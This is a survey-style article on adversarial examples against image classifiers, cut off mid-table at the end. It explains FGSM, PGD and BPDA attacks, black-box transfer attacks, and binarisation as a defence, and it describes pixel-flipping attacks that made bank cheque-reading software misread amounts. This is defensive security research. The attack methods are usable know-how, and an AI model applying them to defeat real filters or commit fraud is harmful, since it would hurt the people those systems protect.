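# Defending image classifiers against adversarial examples: binarisation, adversarial training and their limits

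## Adversarial examples and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. In images, the alteration can be too small to see. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs almost as accurately as people do will mislabel the same photographs after such a change, often with high confidence. This weakness matters wherever someone gains from a wrong label, as with a filter for banned images or a face-recognition lock.

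Researchers have studied adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences. Some clean the image before the classifier receives it, for instance by turning every pixel black or white. Others train the classifier on adversarial examples, and a smaller group comes with mathematical proofs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing defences properly. Anyone judging a defence therefore needs to know how the attacks work.

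### What a classifier computes

To a computer, a grey image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, running here from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A classifier is a function that turns the list into one score per class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, these scores are the logits $Z(x)$. A last step, the softmax, rescales them to numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest:

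$$C(x) = \arg\max_i \, \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))_i$$

People usually read the softmax outputs as probabilities and the largest of them as the classifier's confidence.

Training sets the function's many adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$. It uses a measure of error, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it gives a low one. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly, and adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image $x$, written $\nabla_x L$, which shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, computes this whole gradient in one pass.

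### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found such changes for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They altered a set of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

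A second group came to the problem from computer security, where spammers had long disguised messages to get past learned filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They altered an image of a 3 by following the gradient of the classifier's score until it was classified as a 7. They limited the total change in grey level, and their algorithm moved the image back to that limit whenever a step exceeded it. In its simplest form, the attack produced digits that only weakly resembled a 7.

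Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file got it past a linear detector almost every time, whereas neural networks seemed much more robust. They traced the difference to flat regions of the network's score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones allowed the search to continue. Hiding gradients without removing the adversarial examples was later called gradient masking, and it has misled many evaluations since.

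### Measuring a change

Write $\delta$ for the difference between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner set out the three measures in common use:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount.

In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1, an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $L_0$ distance of 784. The measures can rank two changes in opposite orders, so a claim of robustness means little unless the measure is specified.

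The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make on the stated measure. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst change within the budget, that is, the share of images for which

$$C(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

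Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on every allowed change to an image. Clean accuracy can be estimated from a sample of images, but testing a sample of changes can't establish which one is worst. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a change that works. Robust accuracy measured with real attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

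These budgets are also a crude measure of what people notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but, for most pictures, a large one on any of these measures. Carlini and colleagues grant that the budgets do not match real threats well, but defend them because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. On that view, a good result within a budget is a minimum requirement and is little evidence of robustness to larger or different changes.

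### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows the effect with nothing hidden. Suppose it computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ over 784 pixels and answers "7" when the score is positive. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.1. The most damaging change moves each pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction that its weight makes harmful. Each pixel then contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, all in the same direction:

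$$|\Delta s| = 784 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.784$$

If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change instead, the contributions are the same size but mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.028$. If the classifier classifies a 7 correctly by a margin of 0.5, the aligned change would flip the answer, but the random change would do so only if its sum were about 18 standard deviations from the mean.

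The aligned change beats the typical random one by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, which is 28 here and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. (On a real digit most pixels already sit at 0 or 1 and can move only one way. If that blocks half of the wanted moves, the shift is nearer 0.39, still far beyond chance.)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general argument that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each one stays the same size. In a test on a linear model separating 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

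They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around a given image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise of near-linearity directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example therefore explains why high dimension favours the attacker, but only partly explains why deep networks are vulnerable.

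### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, carries the linear recipe over to any network with a gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues defined it by

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the loss for the correct label, takes its gradient with respect to the pixels and keeps only the signs. The attacker can discard the sizes because an $L_\infty$ budget allows every pixel to move equally far, and any movement in the right direction helps. The attacker then adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign to each pixel and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. To reach one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead.

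A single step is crude, but it greatly reduces an undefended network's accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. They also showed that the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network for large photographs, gave to one picture.

A single step trusts the slope at the original image all the way to the edge of the budget. Since the function bends, the slope goes stale. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes it after each small move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

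$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget. One run goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
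3. Return any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep it between 0 and 1. With an original value of 0.50 and a budget of 0.1, a pixel that has reached 0.61 goes back to 0.60.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For small colour photographs, they used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, about 0.031. The reported accuracy depends on the attack. After adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), their photograph classifier was 56.1% accurate against FGSM and 45.8% accurate against 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten points.

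Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from networks whose gradients are informative. A preprocessing step that snaps pixels to black or white has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker must compute gradients through a smooth substitute, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

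### What the attacker knows

Both methods above are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and any preprocessing. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the system and can at most submit images and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and submits them to another, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

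Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks with different architectures on one half of a digit collection and a third network on the other half. They then made adversarial examples for one of the first two networks, using the smallest changes that worked. The other network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of them, and the network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, these figures rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. The smallest change that fools one model transfers poorly, so an attacker who can make larger changes should do so.

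*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) turned transfer into an attack method. The attacker sends images to the target model, trains a substitute on the labels it returns, makes adversarial examples against the substitute and uses them on the target. After 800 queries, this succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% of the time against one hosted by Google. The substitute need not be the same kind of model as the target, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). The success rates come from commercial services of a decade ago, so they are weak evidence about any service now. However, the method needs no access to the target's internals, so keeping the weights private does not prevent it.

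Defenders should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system, as with random numbers drawn anew for each image. Robustness to white-box attacks also implies robustness to black-box ones, but the converse is not true. White-box testing remained the most common kind in the field, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST, still has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

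A threat model states what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants. A success rate has no meaning without one. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots and vehicles, and it also warns against comparing rates measured under different threat models.

### The image collections

Most of the experiments on defences use one of five public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual size in pixels | Numbers per image | Classes |
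|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| GTSRB | colour photographs of German traffic signs | varies, often rescaled to 32 × 32 | 3,072 at that size | 43 |
| ImageNet | large colour photographs of objects and animals | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at that size | 1,000 |

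Goodfellow and colleagues noted that MNIST images are essentially binary, each pixel standing for ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits after changes that would spoil a photograph. Researchers therefore allow a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10, and a defence's success on MNIST is weak evidence that it will work on photographs. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can then be right.

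### What a defender must settle first

In the standard experiment, the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep the change invisible and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture as long as the audience can still follow the fight, and a spammer creates the image from scratch. Where users can upload any image, changes within a budget of 8/255 are only a small part of what an attacker can do.

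An attacker who uploads a file controls each pixel value exactly, whereas one standing in front of a camera needs a change that survives distance and lighting, as printed and patch attacks are designed to do. In either case, it is safest to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier (the white-box setting). A defender who can retrain after seeing an attack has an easier task than one whose classifier must withstand every future attack without retraining, and most published defences are claimed to achieve the latter.

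Finally, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. A malware filter fails when it passes a malicious program, but an attacker gains little from getting a harmless program blocked. Sometimes the easiest attack has nothing to do with the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and defeats the classifier every time. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the car's designers should want a classifier that reads ordinary signs less well in exchange for resisting changes nobody can see.

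## Converting digits to black and white

Binarisation, or thresholding, turns every pixel black or white before the classifier receives the image. On handwritten digits, it lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and leaves far fewer pixels that an attacker can usefully change. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020), text-recognition software, including programs that read bank cheques, typically binarises its input. Many systems therefore have this defence whether or not their designers intended it. How well it protects against an attacker who knows about it is less clear. Published accuracies under attack range from about 75% to 99%, probably mostly because the attacks differ.

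### The procedure

The defender picks a threshold, usually 0.5, and sets every pixel below it to 0 and every other pixel to 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write this as the simplest case of a rounding rule that keeps $k$ evenly spaced levels:

$$T(x)_i = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x_i + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $k = 2$, a pixel at 0.4 becomes $\lfloor 0.9 \rfloor = 0$ and a pixel at 0.6 becomes $\lfloor 1.1 \rfloor = 1$.

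Where lighting or paper varies, a defender can use Otsu's method, which picks a threshold for each image. It tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that splits the pixel values into two groups with the least variation inside each. Because the threshold depends on the image, an attacker can shift it a little by altering pixels. The arithmetic below assumes a fixed threshold.

The defender then either keeps the existing network or retrains it on binarised digits. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network's accuracy on clean MNIST images fell from 99.17% to 98.76% without retraining and to 99.09% with retraining.

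### Which pixels can flip

If the altered image and the original become identical after preprocessing, the classifier must give them the same label. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker can push a pixel across only if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ means between 0.2 and 0.8. A black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 is set back to 0, and a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 is set back to 1.

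Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that about 82% are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the other 10% spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. About three quarters of that last group lie between 0.2 and 0.8, or about 59 of the 784 pixels in each digit. Using a different method, Chen and colleagues found a similar number, with 47 pixels that an attacker can flip in their median image.

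Without binarisation, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move the score of the previous section's linear classifier, which has 784 weights of size 0.01, by at most 784 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 2.35. With binarisation, the attacker can change only 59 pixels, but each changes by a full 1, so the limit is 59 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.59, about a quarter of the original limit. Binarisation should therefore make a digit classifier much harder to fool within this budget, though not immune.

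A threshold $\tau$ protects black pixels only while $\varepsilon$ is below $\tau$, and white ones only while it is below $1 - \tau$. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, set the threshold at 0.3 and tested it with FGSM. Accuracy was 91% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 5% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where the defence amplified the attack because many background pixels passed the threshold and turned fully white. A threshold of 0.5 protects black and white pixels equally. The 2019 paper *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* treats a thresholded digit classifier as robust to changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel, an estimate that fits pure black and white pixels but not grey ones.

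### The claim that text is safe

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) made the boldest claim for binarisation, concluding in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Their network classified 98.96% of MNIST test digits correctly but misclassified all 10,000 of their stored FGSM examples. After they binarised the images with Otsu's method, the same network correctly classified 99.24% of the FGSM examples and 98.76% of the clean digits. It probably did better on the FGSM examples because an attack normally starts from a digit that the network already classifies correctly.

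The stored examples were a weak test. An earlier project had made them against the undefended network, raising $\varepsilon$ for each digit only until the label changed. Such an example lies just across the boundary between two labels, so many small disturbances will push it back. Other results in the paper support this. Shifting the digits sideways by one pixel raised accuracy from 0% to 65.29%, and trimming them by one pixel and resizing them raised it to 78.28%. Adding up the network's predictions over five slightly different crops gave 90.94%. A one-pixel shift is not a credible defence, so a high score on these examples is little evidence that binarisation is one. An attacker who knew about the threshold would have looked for changes that cross it.

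Much of Graese and colleagues' argument concerns scanners and cameras, which blur and shift an image before the classifier receives it. They noted that this protection disappears when an attacker submits the image digitally, for instance to get past an image filter or to change the amount paid into the attacker's own bank account.

Four years later, Balkanski and colleagues attacked systems of exactly that kind. Their basic method needs no gradient, only the confidence scores that the system returns:

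1. Start from the black-and-white image and try flipping each pixel in turn.
2. Keep the one flip that most reduces the system's confidence in the correct label.
3. Repeat until the label changes or the number of flips reaches a limit.

Researchers trained a network on binarised MNIST to 99.0% clean accuracy and attacked 100 digits that it classified correctly. Flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels was enough to make it misclassify 80% of them. A refined version of the attack flips only pixels on the border between black and white, where a viewer is less likely to notice the change. Flipping a single pixel also made Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading printed text, misread about half of 100 four-letter words as different English words.

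They also licensed commercial software that American banks use for cheques deposited by phone. It reads the amount in both figures and words, and flags the cheque if the two disagree. The attack therefore has to produce the same wrong amount in both places, and it did so on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case the software read a cheque for $401 as $701. The changes would not need to survive printing and photography, because an attacker can give the deposit app an image file in place of the camera's picture.

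Turning a black pixel white changes it by 1, far more than an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows. These attacks therefore don't measure how robust a binarised classifier is within that budget. But they do refute the broader claim that binarised text is safe, since someone committing cheque fraud has no reason to stay within the budget.

### Getting a gradient through the threshold

PGD cannot search within the budget, because the threshold's slope is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the network's gradient by this slope, so the result is zero for every pixel and PGD never leaves its random starting point.

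An unmodified PGD test of a binarised classifier therefore tests only robustness to random noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a random start flips on average a quarter of the pixels that can flip, about 15 of 59. As the linear example in the previous section showed, random changes do far less harm than coordinated ones. The tester would report a high robust accuracy, much of it due to gradient masking.

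Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA to get round steps of this kind. Backpropagation has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. BPDA leaves the real preprocessing in place on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it substitutes a smooth function $g$ that resembles the preprocessing but has a usable slope. Where $f$ stands for the attacker's loss as a function of the binarised image, the estimated gradient for pixel $i$ is

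$$\frac{\partial f(T(x))}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z = T(x)} \cdot g'(x_i).$$

The simplest substitute is $g(x) = x$, which has a slope of 1. It works because preprocessing usually leaves an image looking much the same. Athalye and colleagues used it to break a defence that reduces the number of levels each pixel can take. Binarisation is the extreme case of this kind of reduction.

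Chen and colleagues used a curve that follows the threshold more closely. It averages the permitted levels and gives more weight to those near the pixel's value. For the levels 0 and 1, the formula reduces to

$$g(x) = \frac{e^{-\alpha(1-x)}}{e^{-\alpha x} + e^{-\alpha(1-x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(1-2x)}}, \qquad g'(x) = 2\alpha\, g(x)\,\big(1 - g(x)\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises at 0.5, and they used $\alpha = 10$ for MNIST. For a pixel at 0.4, the attack goes as follows.

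1. On the forward pass, the threshold turns 0.4 into 0, and the network computes its loss on the real black-and-white image.
2. Backpropagation through the network gives a gradient for this pixel. Suppose it is +0.05, meaning that the loss would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter.
3. The threshold's true slope is 0, so the attacker uses the curve instead. Its value is $1/(1 + e^{2}) = 0.12$ and its slope is 20 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 2.1. The estimated gradient is 0.05 × 2.1 = 0.105.
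4. The estimate is positive, so PGD raises the pixel by one step, say from 0.40 to 0.41. The network's input stays the same until the tenth step, when the pixel reaches 0.50 and turns white.

The curve slopes upwards everywhere, so multiplying by its slope never changes the sign of a gradient. Standard PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the curve and the simpler $g(x) = x$ produce the same moves. The choice between them matters only in variants that use the gradient's size, such as those that average gradients over several steps.

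If an attacker used the curve on both passes, the network would receive a grey 0.12 where the real system gives it a black 0, so the attack would be aimed at a different system from the real one. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing both passes was either useless or many times less effective against the defences they tried it on.

BPDA is still an approximation. The network's gradient estimates the effect of a slight brightening, but a pixel that crosses the threshold jumps from 0 to 1. The attack can therefore change the wrong pixels, and it usually needs more steps than PGD on an undefended network.

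Binarisation can also hinder people who use adversarial distortions as a defence. *blessing in disguise*, a 2019 work, describes an effort to design text puzzles that people can read and automated solvers cannot. Binarisation in the solvers removed the distortions, so the work included a smooth approximation of binarisation when generating the images.

### How much robustness remains

Chen and colleagues took the ordinary and the adversarially trained MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues released, put the threshold in front of them and attacked them with 100 steps of BPDA at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Eykholt and colleagues ran a similar comparison a year later, but trained their binarised networks with the threshold already in place.

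| Network | Clean, Chen and colleagues | Robust, Chen and colleagues | Clean, Eykholt and colleagues | Robust, Eykholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no threshold | 99.17% | 0.00% | 99.17% | 0% |
| Ordinary, threshold added afterwards | 98.76% | 75.39% | – | – |
| Ordinary, trained or retrained with threshold | 99.09% | 80.91% | 98.93% | 74.64% |
| Adversarially trained, no threshold | 98.40% | 92.72% | 98.04% | 89.72% |
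| Adversarially trained, threshold added afterwards | 98.18% | 97.32% | – | – |
| Adversarially trained or retrained with threshold | 98.49% | 92.89% | 99.29% | 91% |

Thresholding the input thus lets a network that otherwise has no robustness against this attack keep about three quarters of its accuracy. BPDA already works around the missing gradient, so gradient masking alone does not explain the gain. Most of it presumably comes from the pixels that the attacker can no longer change. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) even judged the adversarially trained network not much better than simple binarisation.

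Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the two levels from the data, either by taking the most common pixel values or by clustering. The ordinary network with the threshold added afterwards had robust accuracies of 75.35% and 75.43% respectively, practically the same as with plain rounding. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so choosing the levels more carefully can help only a little.

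For an ordinary network trained on binarised digits, Chen and colleagues report 80.91% accuracy under attack, while Eykholt and colleagues report 74.64%. The gap is most likely due to the number of attempts per digit. Eykholt and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points and counted the digit as lost if any run succeeded. Chen and colleagues mention no restarts. When Eykholt and colleagues attacked their network without restarts during training, its accuracy reached 80% within about three minutes, close to the figure Chen and colleagues report.

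The results for networks without a threshold support the same conclusion. Adversarial training alone gives 92.72% in one paper and 89.72% in the other, though the slightly different clean accuracies suggest that the two groups may not have used the same released network. Repeated attacks would probably also lower Chen and colleagues' 75.39% for the threshold added afterwards by several points.

In the abstract of *Binary thresholding defense against adversarial attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that thresholding gives 99.0% clean accuracy on MNIST and 91.2% under white-box PGD, slightly better than adversarial training. The accuracy under attack is more than 16 points above the result of Eykholt and colleagues for an ordinary binarised network. A smaller budget, fewer steps, a single start or an attack without a substitute gradient could each produce such a gap, and the abstract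 doesn't rule out any of them. Until someone repeats the test with BPDA and restarts at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a defender should plan on about 75%.

Eykholt and colleagues found that a binarised network also trains faster than an adversarially trained one. Binarisation requires no attack during training, so each step took 22 milliseconds instead of 236. The binarised network reached 80% robust accuracy, measured without restarts, in 2.9 minutes, whereas the adversarially trained one took 96. Combining the two methods gave 90% in 19 minutes, compared with 273 for adversarial training alone.

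Binarisation also helps when the attacker exceeds the budget that the defender planned for. At $\varepsilon = 0.35$, the accuracy of the network adversarially trained for 0.3 fell from 89.72% to 34.88%. The binarised network without adversarial training fell only from 74.64% to 64.11%, and the network with both defences kept 87.13%. The binarised networks lost less accuracy because raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.35 lets the attacker flip only about ten more pixels per digit, those between 0.15 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.85. The black background stays out of reach until the budget approaches 0.5.

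### Checking every image the attacker can reach

Attacks can only give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, but binarisation also makes it possible to prove robustness. However many grey values the attacker can choose from, the network receives only black-and-white images, and the defender can list all the ones the attacker could produce. Chen and colleagues used this to certify robustness.

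Take a pixel with value $x_i$. Let $c^*$ be the level it rounds to and $c$ the other level. After a change of at most $\varepsilon$, the pixel lies no further than $|x_i - c^*| + \varepsilon$ from $c^*$ and no nearer than $|x_i - c| - \varepsilon$ to $c$. It must still round to $c^*$ if the second distance is larger than the first, that is, if

$$|x_i - c| > |x_i - c^*| + 2\varepsilon.$$

A pixel at 0.3 is 0.3 from black and 0.7 from white. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the condition is 0.7 > 0.5, which is true, so the pixel stays black whatever the attacker does. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the condition is 0.7 > 0.9, which is false, so the attacker can turn the pixel white.

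With two levels, each fixed pixel has one possible value and each free pixel has two, so $m$ free pixels give $2^m$ possible images. The defender runs the network on all of them. If it labels every image correctly, no change within the budget can fool it on that digit. If it mislabels any, the attacker has a working adversarial example, because an $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker set each free pixel independently.

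Chen and colleagues ran the check on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, skipping any whose list exceeded a set length. Their network's clean accuracy of 98.1% suggests that it was the adversarially trained one with the threshold added afterwards.

| Budget ε | Proved robust | Fooled by an image on the list | List too long to check | Longest list allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% | $2^{30}$ |
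| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% | $2^{30}$ |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% | $2^{26}$ |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% | $2^{25}$ |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% | $2^{25}$ |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% | $2^{25}$ |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the check proves 96.43% of the digits robust, shows that 2.27% are not, and leaves only 1.3% undecided. Robust accuracy on this test set therefore lies between 96.43% and 97.73%, a narrower range than most tests of any defence give. Chen and colleagues compared their result with 94.18%, the best certified accuracy they knew of at that budget, which came from a far more elaborate method. Allowing for the chance that the test digits were unusually easy, they estimated with 99% confidence that robust accuracy on new digits of the same kind would be 94.97% or more.

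At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the same method proves robustness for only 4.31% of the digits. It gives no answer for 95.67%, because their lists of possible images are too long to check, so the low figure is no evidence that the classifier is weak. Each additional free pixel doubles the list. Chen and colleagues report a median of 47 free pixels, which would give a list of about 140 trillion images, some four million times the longest they allowed.

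The table also casts doubt on the highest figure in the earlier comparison. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ can still use any image that fools the network at 0.1, so at least 2.27% of the digits must fail at the larger budget too. When Chen and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network at 0.3, using the same levels as in the certificate, only 2.76% failed. Either tripling the budget barely helps an attacker, or BPDA missed many of the changes that the larger budget allows.

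The second explanation seems more likely. Wang and colleagues found that the early layers of adversarially trained networks perform a kind of thresholding. Such a layer may not respond when a fully black pixel brightens slightly. BPDA measures the network's gradient at that point, so in that case the gradient would not show which pixels to flip. When Chen and colleagues retrained this network with the threshold in place, the measured robust accuracy fell to 92.89%, close to the 91% that Eykholt and colleagues found with 20 restarts. Trying actual flips among the free pixels, as Balkanski and colleagues did without a limit on brightness, would not need the gradient and would be a better test of the 97.32%.

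## Why black-and-white conversion fails on photographs

Most pixels of a handwritten digit are already close to black or white, so rounding them changes little and leaves an attacker few pixels to flip. Photographs contain every shade in between, and rounding them to two levels per colour channel destroys shading and colour that the classifier needs. Using many levels preserves this detail, but the levels are then so close together that a small change moves a pixel from one to the next. Chen and colleagues looked for a workable compromise on four datasets besides MNIST, but found none for photographs that comes near the result on digits.

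### Few levels or many

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with single-pixel images. They divide the range of pixel values from 0 to 1 into stripes of equal width, with neighbouring stripes belonging to opposite classes. With ten stripes and two levels, each level includes images from both classes, so the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time. With ten levels, one in the middle of each stripe, a classifier can be right every time. But each stripe is only 0.1 wide, so a change of 0.05 is enough to move almost every image into a neighbouring stripe.

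In this example the correct answer changes from stripe to stripe, so no classifier could be robust. A small change to a photograph can flip the network's label, but the correct answer stays the same. Because very small changes fool an ordinary network, Chen and colleagues assume that its labels alternate over very small distances around almost every image. Rounding applies the same rule to every pixel, regardless of the rest of the image, so it is unlikely to merge only images that should share a label. This argument makes the failure plausible but does not prove it, and it applies only to networks with little robustness of their own.

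A linear classifier shows why the spread of pixel values matters so much. Suppose that pixel values occur equally often everywhere between 0 and 1. With $k$ levels there are $k-1$ thresholds, and an attacker can push a value across one if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. That is true of a share $2\varepsilon(k-1)$ of all values, which at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ comes to 6% with two levels, 44% with eight and 94% with sixteen. Each crossing changes the classifier's input by $1/(k-1)$, and about half of the possible crossings go in the direction the attacker wants. The average useful change per value is therefore

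$$2\varepsilon(k-1) \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{k-1} = \varepsilon,$$

which is what the attacker could achieve without any rounding. Fewer levels mean fewer crossings, but each does proportionally more damage. Two levels help on MNIST because only about 6% of the pixels in the median digit lie within 0.3 of the threshold, whereas evenly spread values would put 60% there. Neural networks aren't linear and real photographs don't have perfectly even pixel values, so this is only a rough guide to what experiments should find.

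### Results on clothing, traffic signs and photographs

Chen and colleagues rounded each colour channel separately and attacked through the rounding with BPDA. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Budget ε | No rounding | 2 levels | 8 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary, retrained | 0.1 | 91.18% / 0.00% | 86.44% / 41.41% | – | – |
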